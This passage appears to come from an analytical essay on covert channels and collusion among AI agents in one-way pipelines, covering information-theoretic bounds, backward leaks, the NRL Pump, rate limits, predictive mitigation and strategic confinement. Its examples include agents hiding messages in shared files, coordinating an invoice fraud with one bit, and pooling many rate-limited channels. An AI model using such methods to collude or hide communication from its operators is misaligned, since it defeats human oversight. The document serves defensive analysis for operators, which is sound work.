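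Accepting some errors does not change this much. Roughgarden's *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives a proof that the one-way cost still grows in proportion to the length of the string, even if A and B share random numbers. Suppose A may send 100,000 bits:

1. A's message determines how B would answer each of the million possible questions. In effect, it picks one list of a million answers, and there are at most 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ lists to pick from.
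2. Any one list is at least three-quarters right for fewer than 2⁸⁶¹'⁰⁰⁰ of A's possible strings.
3. All the lists together therefore reach that standard for fewer than 2⁹⁶¹'⁰⁰⁰ strings, a negligible share of the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ that A might hold.

So for almost every string, B would be wrong about more than a quarter of the positions. *Indexing*, a version of the proof written for a computer to check, gives a weaker bound that also covers short strings. If the string has at least 300 bits and the message is a tenth as long as the string, B is wrong more than one time in nine.

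The minimum rate for restarting failed servers also applies here and gives more precise figures, because in both cases B has to match random bits that only A can see. B needs about 531,000 bits from A to be right 90% of the time, and about 919,000 to be right 99% of the time. With 100,000 bits, B can be right at most 68% of the time.

A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, or about 20,000 words of English. The researcher can save all its notes in a folder, and the checker can read just the part it needs, because the bound applies only to what the researcher has to make available. But this works only if the researcher wrote down the answer. If the checker needs the date of an interview and the notes don't include it, the checker can't ask the researcher to find out.

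Making everything available also gives A much more room for other messages. Suppose A and B agree beforehand on 1,000 of the million positions, and A overwrites the bits there with a message. About half of the message bits will match the originals, so the bit B needs for its task will be wrong only about once in 2,000 times. Because the operator blocks B's 20-bit question, A sends a million bits instead of one.

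The operator could instead add a second researcher after the checker to look up the missing date, then a second writer to correct the draft. Nothing would return to the first three agents, but the new ones would have to read much of what their predecessors had read.

### Replies do not raise the forward rate

Closing the return path does not generally slow what A can send forward, though the index problem might suggest that it does. In *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956), Shannon showed that feedback, which here means that A learns exactly what B received, does not change the capacity of a memoryless channel. In such a channel, the noise in each use is independent of earlier uses.

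Suppose A sends one bit per file, and half the files get lost at random. With feedback, A can resend each bit until it arrives, which takes two files per bit on average.

Without feedback, A can deliver 1,000 bits by preparing 2,200 files. A and B have agreed on a random selection of the 1,000 bits for each file, and the file records whether the number of 1s in that selection is odd or even. About 1,100 files arrive, and B can almost always solve the resulting equations for all 1,000 bits. The rate is about 0.45 bits per file prepared, approaching 0.5 for longer messages.

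Feedback cannot raise the rate above half a bit per use because it changes what A sends next but not how the noise affects it. If the channel has capacity C, B learns at most C bits on average from each use, however A chooses its signals, so B learns at most nC bits from n uses.

This is consistent with the index problem because B's replies give A different information in the two settings. In Shannon's setting, B reports what it received, which helps A choose its next signal but doesn't change which message B needs. In the index problem, B tells A something only B knew, which makes nearly all of A's string irrelevant. Replies can therefore greatly reduce how much A has to send without letting A send any faster.

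Feedback can also help a sender that must avoid all errors. Shannon describes five signals in a ring, where the receiver may confuse neighbours. The receiver can always distinguish two signals that are not neighbours, so A can send one bit per use. Shannon also found five pairs of signals that the receiver can never confuse with each other, so sending signals in pairs gives 1.16 bits per use. László Lovász proved in 1979 that A cannot do better without feedback. With feedback, the limit is 1.32 bits per use.

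Shannon's result does not cover channels with memory, and the load on a shared server is probably such a channel, since a busy server is often still busy a second later. *The Capacity of the Gaussian Channel with Feedback* (1970) proves that feedback can at most double the capacity of one much-studied kind of channel with memory. Closing the return path might therefore reduce the forward rate somewhat, but an operator who wants a low forward rate has to limit it separately.

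### Collusion without replies

A one-way pipeline lets A send B a plan but does not let them negotiate. Suppose A could carry out any of five plans, each of which needs B's help, and there is an independent 50% chance that B can help with each one. If B can reply, they fail only when B can't help with any of them, so they succeed 97% of the time. If A has to commit to one plan before B's turn, they succeed 50% of the time.

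A also gets no acknowledgement. Suppose A gains one point from a joint plan if B joins in and loses four points if B does not. A should go ahead only if it estimates that B is more than 80% likely to join. B doesn't face this risk, because it can see what A did before deciding.

Finally, A can't check whether B kept an agreement. This matters most when the agents have different interests, for instance because they work for different companies. Suppose that in each round A and B can each give up one point to give the other three. If both can see what happened, an agent that cheats gains one extra point in that round, but the other then stops cooperating, so the cheat gets two points fewer in every later round. Neither gains by cheating if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round.

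In the pipeline, A never learns whether B returned the favour. B can save a point each round without affecting what A does, and if A expects this, it has no reason to do B any favours. (The three points must come from something A can't observe, such as a confidential evaluation. Otherwise B's choice would affect what A sees, and the arrangement would not be a one-way pipeline.)

Agents with the same goal have no such problem. If A and B both care only about their combined score, each favour adds two points, so both have a reason to do favours even if they never hear back. Two copies of one model may share a goal like this. They may also need fewer acknowledgements, because A can often predict B's response by simulating it. But if the checker discovers that nobody reads the logs, the researcher can't use that discovery, although the checker could use it if the researcher had made it.

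Economists have studied how much the loss of communication matters for agents with different interests. In *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna analyse firms that want to keep prices high. Each firm sets its price secretly and sees only its own sales, which depend partly on chance. A firm whose sales fall therefore can't tell whether a rival cut its price or customers bought less.

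The firms can monitor each other better if they report their sales. While they charge similar prices, their sales rise and fall together, so honest reports tend to match. If one firm secretly cuts its price, its sales stop moving with the others', and the firm can no longer guess what figure would match their reports. The mismatch can trigger a price war, which makes cheating less attractive.

Awaya and Krishna identify conditions under which firms that talk can earn almost as much as they would by colluding perfectly, while firms that don't talk always fall short by a definite amount. The firms must care enough about future profits, each firm's own sales must be a poor guide to its rivals' prices, and sales must be closely correlated when prices are similar. Removing messages therefore lowers the most these firms can earn by colluding, but they may still keep prices above the competitive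 level.

This model removes messages in both directions, whereas a pipeline keeps them in one. If only firm A could report its sales, B could compare them with its own and catch A cheating, but A could not do the same to B. B could also punish A with a price war, because B's prices affect A's sales through the market. In a strict pipeline, A would never observe any punishment by B, so punishment would deter A only if A expected it from the start.

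The same loss can harm honest cooperation. In a later paper, Awaya and Krishna observe that antitrust laws restrict communication on the premise that this limits collusion. They also note that many organisations encourage hard work by having employees report on each other, though the reports can't be verified.

### How real pipelines leak backwards

A diagram of a pipeline usually shows only the work products. The software that moves them can give earlier agents information about later ones in several ways:

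- The writer gets a confirmation when the checker has received a draft, so the checker can signal by delaying it.
- The writer gets an error message because the checker's files have filled a shared disk.
- The operator reruns the writer whenever the checker rejects a draft. If the writer can see which of four permitted attempts it is on, it can learn up to two bits.
- The researcher starts its next topic as soon as the checker finishes the last one, so its starting time reveals how long the checker took.

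Read-only web access can add another path, for example through a page that displays its visitor count.

An operator can remove some of these paths easily. Separate disks prevent the error, and a fixed timetable hides how long the checker took. The writer learns nothing from a rerun if the operator starts a fresh copy with the same instructions and an empty folder, and the copy has no other way to tell that it is a rerun. Confirmations are harder to remove because they make the transfer reliable.

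### The NRL Pump

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, addresses this problem for a low-security system, Low, that sends messages to a high-security one, High. In a pipeline, Low would be the writer and High the checker.

High could read messages from Low's memory, or Low could write them into High's memory without getting a reply. In either case, Low can't tell whether High has received a message. Low may delete a message before High reads it, or keep sending after High has crashed. If High confirms each message, Low can send reliably, but High can then signal to Low by varying when it confirms.

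Suppose a buffer between them is full, so Low has to wait until High removes a message. High can do this after one millisecond to signal 0, or after two to signal 1. The number of different signals that last exactly k milliseconds is

N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2)

because each signal ends with either a short wait or a long one. This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618, or 0.694 bits per millisecond, which is 694 bits per second. If High also uses waits of three, four or more milliseconds, the capacity approaches 1,000 bits per second but never exceeds it.

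The Pump is a trusted device that sits between the two systems:

1. It stores Low's message in its own buffer and sends Low the confirmation itself.
2. It passes the message to High separately and keeps a moving average of how long High takes to confirm.
3. It adds a random delay to each confirmation it sends to Low, so that Low's average wait roughly matches High's average response time.

The delay slows honest users very little, because Low cannot keep sending faster than High receives without filling the buffer. It also makes the buffer less likely to fill, and High can hold up an individual confirmation only when the buffer is full. Kang and Moskowitz chose a random delay with no upper limit. If it had one, High could send a clear signal by making Low wait longer than the limit.

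High can still try to fill the buffer by slowing down, but this raises the moving average and delays later confirmations too. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that the Pump lowers the worst-case capacity from 1/O to 1/(nO), where O is the fixed time to send a confirmation and n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. If O is one millisecond and n is 100, this capacity falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10.

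Ten bits per second is still 864,000 bits a day. The bound is also partly a judgement. High could signal by raising and lowering the moving average without filling the buffer, and Kang and Moskowitz did not calculate the capacity of that method, though they thought the bound would still hold. Their analysis also requires the average to cover at least as many messages as the buffer holds. Moskowitz and Kang later continued to describe the confirmations as a covert channel whose capacity the Pump keeps within specified limits. In *The Pump*, a retrospective, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck write that they designed the device to "minimize" this threat.

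Agents that exchange only text may not need random delays, because the checker gains control over confirmations only when the buffer fills. A one-terabyte disk can hold ten million drafts of 100 kilobytes each. If the operator's software saves each draft to such a disk and confirms it immediately, the confirmation doesn't depend on the checker, as long as the checker can't fill the disk or slow it down. The writer then knows that its draft was saved, but not whether anyone has read it.

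### Loops closed by repeated runs

A pipeline can pass the purge test in every run and still fail it across several runs. Suppose on Monday the checker lists the mistakes it found, and the operator adds the list to the researcher's instructions for Tuesday. Nothing from the checker reached the researcher on Monday, but in a history covering both days, deleting the checker's commands changes what the researcher sees on Tuesday.

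The result depends on whether Tuesday's researcher counts as the same agent. Rushby's definition assigns each action to a security domain, but the analyst chooses the domains. If the analyst treats Tuesday's researcher, writer and checker as new agents, the system is a one-way pipeline of six agents, which passes.

That result is correct but not very reassuring if Tuesday's researcher has Monday's log and continues the same work. Carlini's coding agents continued from files this way, although no session remembered the one before. Monday's researcher could propose a plan in its log, the checker could reply in its list of mistakes, and Tuesday's researcher could read both and revise the plan. A second researcher placed after the checker could do the same within a single run.

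An operator can create a feedback loop in a one-way pipeline without noticing. A package cache that persists between runs can carry information from later agents back to earlier ones. A person who reads the checker's reports and rewrites the prompts can do the same, as can a company that trains its next model on the pipeline's output.

Even infrequent loops can enforce a bargain. In the example with favours, suppose A learns what B did only once every ten rounds. B can then cheat for ten rounds before A stops cooperating, but B still gains nothing by cheating if there is always at least a 90% chance of another round. If A finds out after every round, a 33% chance is enough. Slower loops therefore make collusion harder for agents that expect to stop working together soon, but have little effect on agents that expect to continue for a long time.

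The operator can break these loops by clearing all shared files between runs and never changing the instructions, but the pipeline will then keep repeating its mistakes. A compromise is to write four versions of the instructions in advance and use the checker's report only to select which one the researcher gets next. If nothing else passes back to the researcher, it can learn at most two bits per run from the checker, however long the report is. That is enough to identify which of four common mistakes to avoid, though a colluding researcher could also use it to learn whether its last message got through.

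## Whether limiting the rate prevents coordination or delays it

An operator who can't close a channel can still slow it down. But even at the two bits per run that four versions of the instructions allow, the checker can send the researcher 24 bits in 12 runs. In general, a message of n bits takes

t = n / r

seconds over a channel that carries r bits per second. This time is finite for every rate above zero, so a constant limit never rules a message out. It can only make the message arrive too late to be useful.

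### Estimating and lowering the rate

Millen pointed out that the purge test doesn't measure how fast information flows. Gligor's guide, which the US National Computer Security Center published as NCSC-TG-030, explains how to estimate the rate of a covert channel in an operating system. To find the highest rate the channel could reach, the analyst assumes that there is no noise and that only the sender and receiver are running. Other programs can cut the rate by up to 75%, but they may be idle when somebody uses the channel.

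One of Gligor's examples is a table with a fixed number of slots for files in use. The sender fills the last slot to send a 1 or leaves it free to send a 0, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file. On an IBM PS/2 computer, this method sent about 47 bits per second. Each bit took 21 milliseconds on average: 3 for the sender to set the table, 12 for the receiver to read and reset it, and 6 for the computer to switch between the two programs and back.

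To slow this channel, the operating system can delay the error message that a program gets when the table is full. Ordinary programs rarely see this message, so the delay barely slows them. Bringing the channel's capacity down to 1 bit per second takes a delay of 6.3 seconds, according to Millen's method, which counts the possible messages of each duration, as in the calculation for the Pump. A delay of just under two seconds would be enough if half of all bits were 1s, but only 1s trigger the delay, so the sender can go faster by using a code with few 1s. The capacity with that shorter delay is about 2.5 bits per second.

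The operator can also add noise, but this may hurt honest users almost as much as it hurts the channel. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a database in which an update goes through only if every user with a copy of the data agrees. The user who asks for the update learns only whether it went through, so an accomplice can send a 1 by vetoing it and a 0 by agreeing. The system can disturb this signal by making users veto at random. The table applies the paper's formulas to 15 users.

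| Chance that a user vetoes at random | Attempts an honest update needs, on average | Capacity, bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 28 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 211 | 0.005 |

Adding noise does much less harm when honest users don't depend on what it disturbs. In another of Gligor's examples, the operating system numbers programs in the order they start, so a receiver that starts two programs can tell from their numbers whether the sender started one in between. Assigning the numbers at random almost removes this channel and does negligible harm.

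### The official thresholds

The US Defense Department's guidelines, which Gligor's guide explains, set two thresholds for covert channels:

- Below 0.1 bits per second, a channel needs no action.
- Above 0.1 bits per second, developers should remove the channel if they can. If they can't, administrators should monitor its use.
- If a channel has to stay, developers should reduce it to 1 bit per second or less wherever possible.

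The department's reasons for these numbers were rough. Slowing a channel can slow the whole system, and the department considered 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. A channel of more than 100 bits per second seemed inappropriate in a secure system because that was about the speed of an old computer terminal. Gligor notes that no specific policy justified either threshold and argues that the right limit depends on what the channel might leak.

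The table shows how long four messages take at the two thresholds, counting a page as 3,000 characters of eight bits each.

| Message | Bits | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 | 4.3 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Page of text | 24,000 | 6.7 hours | 2.8 days |
| Ten megabytes | 80 million | 2.5 years | 25 years |

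The thresholds are practical only for channels that honest users don't need. At 1 bit per second, an agent would take more than two hours to send a bug report of 1,000 characters. An operator might limit agents to that rate when they signal through a server's load, but not when they write to a shared repository.

### Many agents with separate allowances

Suppose 1,200 agents each have a separate channel to the same reader, and each channel has its own rate limit. If all the agents have a copy of the message, each can send a different part of it.

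| Message | 1 bit per second each | 0.1 bits per second each |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Encryption key | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Page of text | 20 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Ten megabytes | 18.5 hours | 7.7 days |

A single bit takes as long to send as before, because the agents can't divide it. The key takes no longer than a single bit, because 256 of the agents can each send one bit. The extra agents cut the time to send the ten megabytes from two and a half years to less than a day.

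Gligor calls this combination of channels parallel aggregation and suggests estimating its rate by adding the individual rates. The senders have to run at the same time, which was a special arrangement on the computers of 1993 but is normal for agents on separate servers. The Defense Department's rules neither required nor recommended that developers consider aggregation, but Gligor advises it. A channel carrying 0.1 bits per second is at the level below which the department asked for no action, but 1,200 such channels together carry 120 bits per second, which is more than the rate that seemed inappropriate for a secure system.

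The operator can instead set one limit for the whole group. If 1,200 agents share 1 bit per second, each can send one bit every 20 minutes, and the group again needs two and a half years to send ten megabytes. With separate limits, an agent that is able to start more agents can use them to raise the group's total. But a shared limit leaves each honest agent with less capacity as the group grows, even if its own task requires just as much information as before.

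### Short messages

A channel with a low average rate can still carry a large message. If agent B can read one note of 1,000 characters from agent A each day, the average is 8,000 bits per 86,400 seconds, or 0.093 bits per second. This is below the lower of the two thresholds, but the whole note arrives at once. An operator who only reduces how often agents can read each other's work may therefore meet an official limit without preventing one agent from sending another a detailed plan.

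Moskowitz and Kang show that a channel with zero capacity can still carry short messages. In their example, the first bit takes one tick of a clock to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, and the capacity in bits per tick is zero. But the first four bits arrive without error after 15 ticks. If a tick is one second, 16 bits take about 18 hours and 32 bits take 136 years. They also mention a channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, because capacity is the rate over a very long time.

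Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose adding a "small message criterion", which specifies what a system may leak by the message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and how accurately it arrives. For example, an operator might decide that agents must not be able to send ten bits with 90% accuracy within a week. They recommend no particular values, but suggest stricter ones for more sensitive information.

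The accuracy matters because capacity assumes that the receiver wants almost no errors. The claim file that gives the reader a wrong answer 11% of the time has a capacity of half a bit per check, but A can approach that rate only in long messages, where a code can protect many bits together. If A has just one bit to send, a single check is enough for B to be right 89% of the time. If B wants to be 99% sure, A has to send the bit seven times so that B can go by the majority.

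### Limiting the total

A rate limit doesn't have to be constant. If the rate falls quickly enough, the total that gets through grows very slowly, or even stops growing. In 2010, Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers of Cornell University developed predictive mitigation, a method of this kind for timing channels. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, by Zhang, Askarov and Myers, extends it to services that answer requests from many users.

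Suppose agents A and B send their code to the same test server. A can slow the server down with heavy tests, and B can notice that its own results arrive late. To limit this, the operator puts a program called a mitigator between the server and B:

1. The mitigator predicts that each of B's results will take one second.
2. If a result is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the second is up, so B can't tell how long the tests really took.
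3. If a result is late, the mitigator doubles its prediction for all later results.

As long as the predictions hold, the timing tells B nothing about the server's load. A can send information only by making a prediction fail. If B receives M results, A can choose which of them is the late one, or make none late, which gives M + 1 possibilities. Because the prediction doubles after every failure, only about log₂ T failures fit into T seconds. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the total, in the case of a single type of request, is

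log₂(M + 1) × (log₂(T + 1) + 1)

bits. If the server returns at most one result per second, M is no larger than T, and the total grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the elapsed time. The table compares this bound with two constant limits.

| Elapsed time | 1 bit per second | 0.1 bits per second | Predictive mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3,600 bits | 360 bits | 151 bits |
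| One day | 86,400 | 8,640 | 285 |
| One year | 31.5 million | 3.15 million | 645 |
| Ten years | 315 million | 31.5 million | 825 |

Under predictive mitigation, sending a 256-bit key takes at least 13 hours, and sending a page of text would take far longer than the age of the universe. A very low constant limit can be stricter early on. At 0.002 bits per second, only 173 bits get through on the first day, but 63,000 do in a year.

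To measure the slowdown, Zhang and colleagues put a mitigator between a web browser and real websites and loaded a page that required 49 requests. When the mitigator used the same prediction for every request to the same host, the average delay almost tripled. When it divided requests into seven types, based on both host and kind of file, the delay rose by only about 30%, and timing could leak at most 850 bits over 100,000 requests. Treating each of the 49 addresses as its own type was about as fast but raised the maximum possible leakage, because A could cause separate failures for each type.

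The delays could be longer for agents, whose jobs vary more in length than web requests. If enough test runs take ten minutes, the prediction rises to 1,024 seconds, and from then on B waits 17 minutes even for a test that takes one second. The bound also covers only the timing of the results. Preventing messages in their contents requires another method, such as a canonical form.

Coding agents can run any program on the command line, so the operator can't rely on every program to work with a mitigator. Wu and Ford (2015) apply the idea in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Programs inside the virtual machine see only an artificial clock, and the hypervisor paces their output to limit what an outside observer can learn from its timing. The prototype works with complete existing operating systems such as Linux.

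A fixed limit on the total information sent is stricter than a limit on the rate. In *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel*, Fletcher, Ren and colleagues start with a processor that hides which parts of its memory a program uses, but not when the program uses them. Their design accesses memory at a steady rate, making dummy accesses when the program needs nothing. The processor can choose among four rates, but only 16 times, at intervals that quadruple. This allows 4¹⁶ possible sequences of rates, so the timing of the accesses can carry at most 32 bits, even if the program runs for 150 years.

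In simulations, this made programs about 20% slower than on the same processor without timing protection. Reducing the limit to 16 bits slowed programs by another 5%. A program's finishing time can reveal up to 62 more bits, though rounding it up to widely spaced moments reduces this to 32.

If nothing else leaks, a cap of 32 bits keeps a 256-bit key from ever getting through. But the cap resets with every run, so eight runs on the same data could reveal the whole key. Fletcher and colleagues solve this by having the processor erase the key to the user's data at the end of a session, so nobody can run the data again. They warn that even repeating the same program on the same data is unsafe, because small variations in memory speed can lead the processor to choose different rates each time, which reveals more.

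Agents that work on one repository for weeks can't follow the rule of using data only once. Their operator would need to count what has leaked across all runs and agents. With a cap of 32 bits each, 1,200 agents could send 38,400 bits in a single run, more than the page of text.

### When delay is enough

Let D be the time for which a message is still useful, and L(D) the most that the channels can carry in that time. If the message has n bits and n is greater than L(D), it can't arrive complete before it becomes useless. For k agents with a constant limit of r bits per second each, L(D) = krD, so the operator needs

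r < n / (kD)

To keep 1,200 agents from passing a 256-bit key within eight hours, for example, the operator would have to limit each of them to less than one bit every 37.5 hours.

Gligor describes a case where a fast covert channel may be acceptable. A system processes 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each, and the channel carries 10,000 bits per second. An accomplice can get about 17 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, and would probably attract attention by continuing for longer. This conclusion assumes that the images are about equally valuable, because an accomplice who wants one particular image can get it in three and a half minutes.

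In Gligor's opposite case, the secret is a 64-bit encryption key that is in use for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, the key leaks in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, which stretches the leak to almost nine hours. But 57 bits still get through in eight hours, and an accomplice could try all 128 possibilities for the other seven. L(D) therefore has to be well below n if the receiver can test its guesses.

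In many tasks, a deadline determines D. If the operator collects the agents' work after an hour, a limit of 0.1 bits per second lets through 360 bits, or 45 characters. A page-long plan can't arrive in time. But if the agents already share a numbered list of 64 plans, A can use six bits to send the number of the chosen plan, which takes a minute.

The receiver also needs time to act, so a faster agent can use later messages. If acting on the plan takes 50 minutes, B can use only the 60 bits that arrive in the first ten minutes. If it takes five minutes, B can use the first 330 bits. And if the operator sets the same task every day and B can keep notes, the message can continue the next day. At 360 bits a day, the full page takes 67 days to arrive.

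Some information is useful only if it arrives before it goes out of date. Suppose that at each of 100 sites a different server may fail every minute, and B has to restart the right ones before the minute ends. A complete report takes 100 bits a minute, but at 0.1 bits per second A can send only six bits in that time. By the minimum-rate formula, B can then be right at no more than about 64% of the sites, compared with 50% by guessing. Sending for longer doesn't help, because the failures will have changed by then.

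Limiting the rate gives less protection when information can be stored and is still useful later. For example, someone who recorded encrypted traffic can still read it if they get the key after the session ends. The limit also gives less protection against agents that react quickly. At 0.1 bits per second, a single bit takes ten seconds to send. If it describes something that will be true for 30 seconds, an agent that needs five seconds to react can use it, but a person who needs a minute can't.

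If agents are ended without keeping any memory, a rate limit can permanently block a message that it would otherwise only delay. Suppose each session lasts an hour and the limit is 1 bit per second, so at most 3,600 bits (450 8-bit characters) arrive per session. If every new copy of B starts with nothing, it never has more than 450 characters of the message, however many sessions follow.

A notes file removes the barrier, as it did for Carlini's agents, and B has the full page after seven sessions. A new copy of A doesn't need notes to continue where the last one stopped, since the two agents could agree in advance that A sends the first part at nine o'clock, the second at ten, and so on. If the limit is one bit per check instead of one bit per second, an agent that checks ten times a second can receive 36,000 bits in an hour, enough for the whole page in a single session.

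Finally, a delay gives people time to notice and intervene. Suppose someone reviews the logs once a day and has a 50% chance of spotting an ongoing transfer at each review. At 1 bit per second, the page of text will usually arrive between two reviews. At 0.1 bits per second, the transfer spans at least two reviews, so it goes unnoticed at most a quarter of the time. A ten-megabyte transfer would span hundreds of reviews even at the higher rate.

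This calculation treats the reviews as independent, but a reviewer who doesn't recognise a signal in one review will probably miss it in the next. Gligor notes that an auditor generally can't read what passes through a covert channel, because the sender can encrypt it, and can't distinguish it from noise. Reviewers are therefore more likely to notice the unusual activity that a long transfer requires than the message itself.

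Stopping the agents also doesn't undo a transfer if the bits they received remain in a file their successors can read. Once the message has arrived, fast agents may act on it well before the next daily review. The operator can reduce this risk by delaying the agents' actions as well as their messages, for instance by holding every change to an outside system until someone approves it. This gives people time to intervene even when the message is a single bit, but it delays honest agents' changes just as long.

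## Why a small channel can have large effects

An operator who limits two agents to a few bits knows how much information they can exchange, but not what they can do with it. Schroeder de Witt argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that capping the number of bits may not usefully limit harm if the agents can reason about each other.

### The strategic confinement argument

Lampson described a service that could hide a customer's data in its bill, and proposed that the customer calculate the bill herself. Suppose she can't, because the billing program is too expensive to rewrite and its owner won't share it. She can then check only that the amount looks plausible. If 16 different amounts would look plausible, each bill can carry up to four bits. Her only guarantee is that the total leakage is at most four bits times the number of bills.

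Now suppose that the service and its owner are agents that can each reason about what the other knows. The argument has four premises:

1. Some channel remains. The owner has to receive a bill, so the customer can't cut the capacity to zero and still use the service.
2. The agents share conventions. Both know which facts about a person usually matter most, much as Schelling's strangers knew about Grand Central Station.
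3. The data contain a short fact of great consequence, such as whether someone is likely to default on a loan. Such a fact has low entropy, which means that it takes few bits to convey.
4. The service spends its few bits on that fact. The conventions already tell the owner what the signal is about, so the signal only has to carry the answer.

It follows that the worst possible harm need not shrink along with the channel. In the extreme case, one bit is enough.

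A program that leaked four random bits of a million-bit record would include any particular bit only once in 250,000 times, while an agent that knows which bit matters can include it every time. Schroeder de Witt contrasts agents with ordinary programs, which have no reason to prefer a credit score to any other part of the record. This overstates the difference, since a dishonest programmer could write a service that always hides the credit score in the last digit of the bill. But an agent can read the data first and then decide what is worth leaking, so nobody has to choose the fact in advance.

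By the note's own account, a limit on leakage still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it doesn't seek out the most damaging fact.
- The agents don't share enough conventions to single out the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The condition on capacity gives less protection than it seems to. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. If only 0.1 bits get through, the condition holds, but the receiver can still be right 68% of the time instead of 50%. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges elsewhere in the note that a safe channel would have to carry almost no information about the fact.

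Rare facts have especially low entropy. If one person in 1,000 has a certain diagnosis, the entropy is about 0.011 bits per person. In a file of 1,000 people, the service could identify everyone who has it with 11 or 12 bits on average.

### One signal and two plans

A signal can be short if it only has to select a plan that both agents already hold. Game theorists study this as correlated equilibrium, which Aumann (1974) introduced in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. The players observe a signal from outside the game, and each has a rule for how to respond to it. The rules form a correlated equilibrium if no player can do better by breaking their rule while the others follow theirs.

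For example, agents A and B share a server that crashes if both run a job at once. The table lists A's points first, then B's.

| | B runs | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A runs | −5, −5 | 4, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Two plans work well: A runs while B waits, or B runs while A waits. If the agents can't tell which plan to use and both follow the same strategy, the best they can do without either gaining by changing is for each to run at random 40% of the time. Sometimes both run and sometimes neither does, and each averages 0.4 points. If both can see a coin toss, A can run on heads and B on tails, which gives each an average of 2.5 points. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because an agent would get −5 instead of 1 by running when it should wait, and 0 instead of 4 by waiting when it should run.

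The coin adds one bit, and it can be a common cause if somebody tosses it before the agents separate. The agents need a channel when the right plan depends on something only one of them has learned.

Suppose a company pays an invoice only if agents A and B both approve it. An accomplice has submitted 1,000 false invoices for $1,000 each. An auditor will check either all the odd-numbered invoices or all the even-numbered ones, with equal probability, and only A learns which. The agents have two plans, one for approving each half. If they approve different halves, the mismatch triggers an investigation.

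Suppose the agents value a successful fraud at +1 point and an investigation at −2. Without a message, B picks the wrong half 50% of the time, so the fraud is worth −0.5 points on average and the agents don't attempt it. With one bit from A, B always picks the right half, so the fraud succeeds and the company loses $500,000. The plans might run to many pages, but A doesn't have to send them.

### Eight hints in Hanabi

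The card game Hanabi shows how much players can do with a restricted signal. Five players hold four cards each, facing outwards, so that they see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, and they score a point for each card played correctly. Players can give a hint only by naming a colour or a number and pointing out every matching card in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses up one of eight tokens, which the team can regain by discarding cards.

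*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015) describes a strategy in which a single hint gives each of the other four players separate advice. The players agree beforehand that the numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card" and that 4 to 7 mean "discard" the same cards. They also agree on how to choose the advice for any hand, so everyone who can see a hand gives it the same number.

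The player giving the hint adds up the four numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by eight. If the remainder is 0 to 3, the player gives a number hint to the first, second, third or fourth player to the left, respectively. If it is 4 to 7, the player gives a colour hint to one of the same four players.

In the paper's example, the four hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. They add up to 6, so the third player to the left gets a colour hint. Each player then subtracts the three numbers they can see:

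| Player | Calculation | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 − (4 + 0 + 2) = 0 | Play the first card |
| Second | 6 − (0 + 0 + 2) = 4 | Discard the first card |
| Third | 6 − (0 + 4 + 2) = 0 | Play the first card |
| Fourth | 6 − (0 + 4 + 0) = 2 | Play the third card |

If the subtraction gives a negative number, the player adds eight until it lies between 0 and 7.

The hint is one of eight possible hints, so it carries three bits, while the four pieces of advice could take 12 bits to write down. This is within the channel's capacity because each player learns only three bits from the hint and gets the rest by looking at the other hands. A listener who couldn't see any cards would learn only the sum.

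A second strategy in the paper uses the hint to tell players about the card in their hand that is most likely to be playable. Everyone can work out which card that is from shared information, so the hint doesn't have to point it out. The strategy also doesn't use separate hint values for kinds of card that are no longer useful. If a card could be any of 16 kinds and three of those are no longer useful, one value covers all three, six others identify one kind each, and the last covers the remaining seven.

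The strategic confinement argument requires this kind of concentration, in which shared knowledge determines what the signal is about and the signal carries only the useful part of the answer. The paper compares both strategies with a version in which players cheat by looking at their own cards, using a million simulated games for each.

| Strategy | Average score out of 25 | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
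| Hints give advice | 23.00 | 16% |
| Hints identify cards | 24.68 | 76% |
| Players see their own cards | 24.87 | 91% |

The players who used hints to identify cards came within 0.19 points of the cheats, although the cheats followed simple rules and could probably have done better. According to *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), a program by Jeff Wu that uses the same idea gets a perfect score in about 90% of four-player games.

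These results depend on an exact agreement made before the game. If the fourth player in the example counted seats in the opposite direction, they would read the hint as a 5 instead of a 6 and play their second card instead of their third. Advice can also go out of date. If two players both hold a red 2, the same hint may lead both to play it, and the second play is an error. The simulations show how well players can do with a good code, but not whether agents would come up with one without help.

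### Measuring a leak by what the receiver gains

Mutual information treats all bits alike, so it can't distinguish a damaging bit from a useless one. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, proposed a measure that can. It uses a gain function, g(w, x), which specifies how much the receiver gains from making the guess w when the secret is x. Before the leak, the receiver's best average gain is

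V = max Σ p(x) g(w, x)

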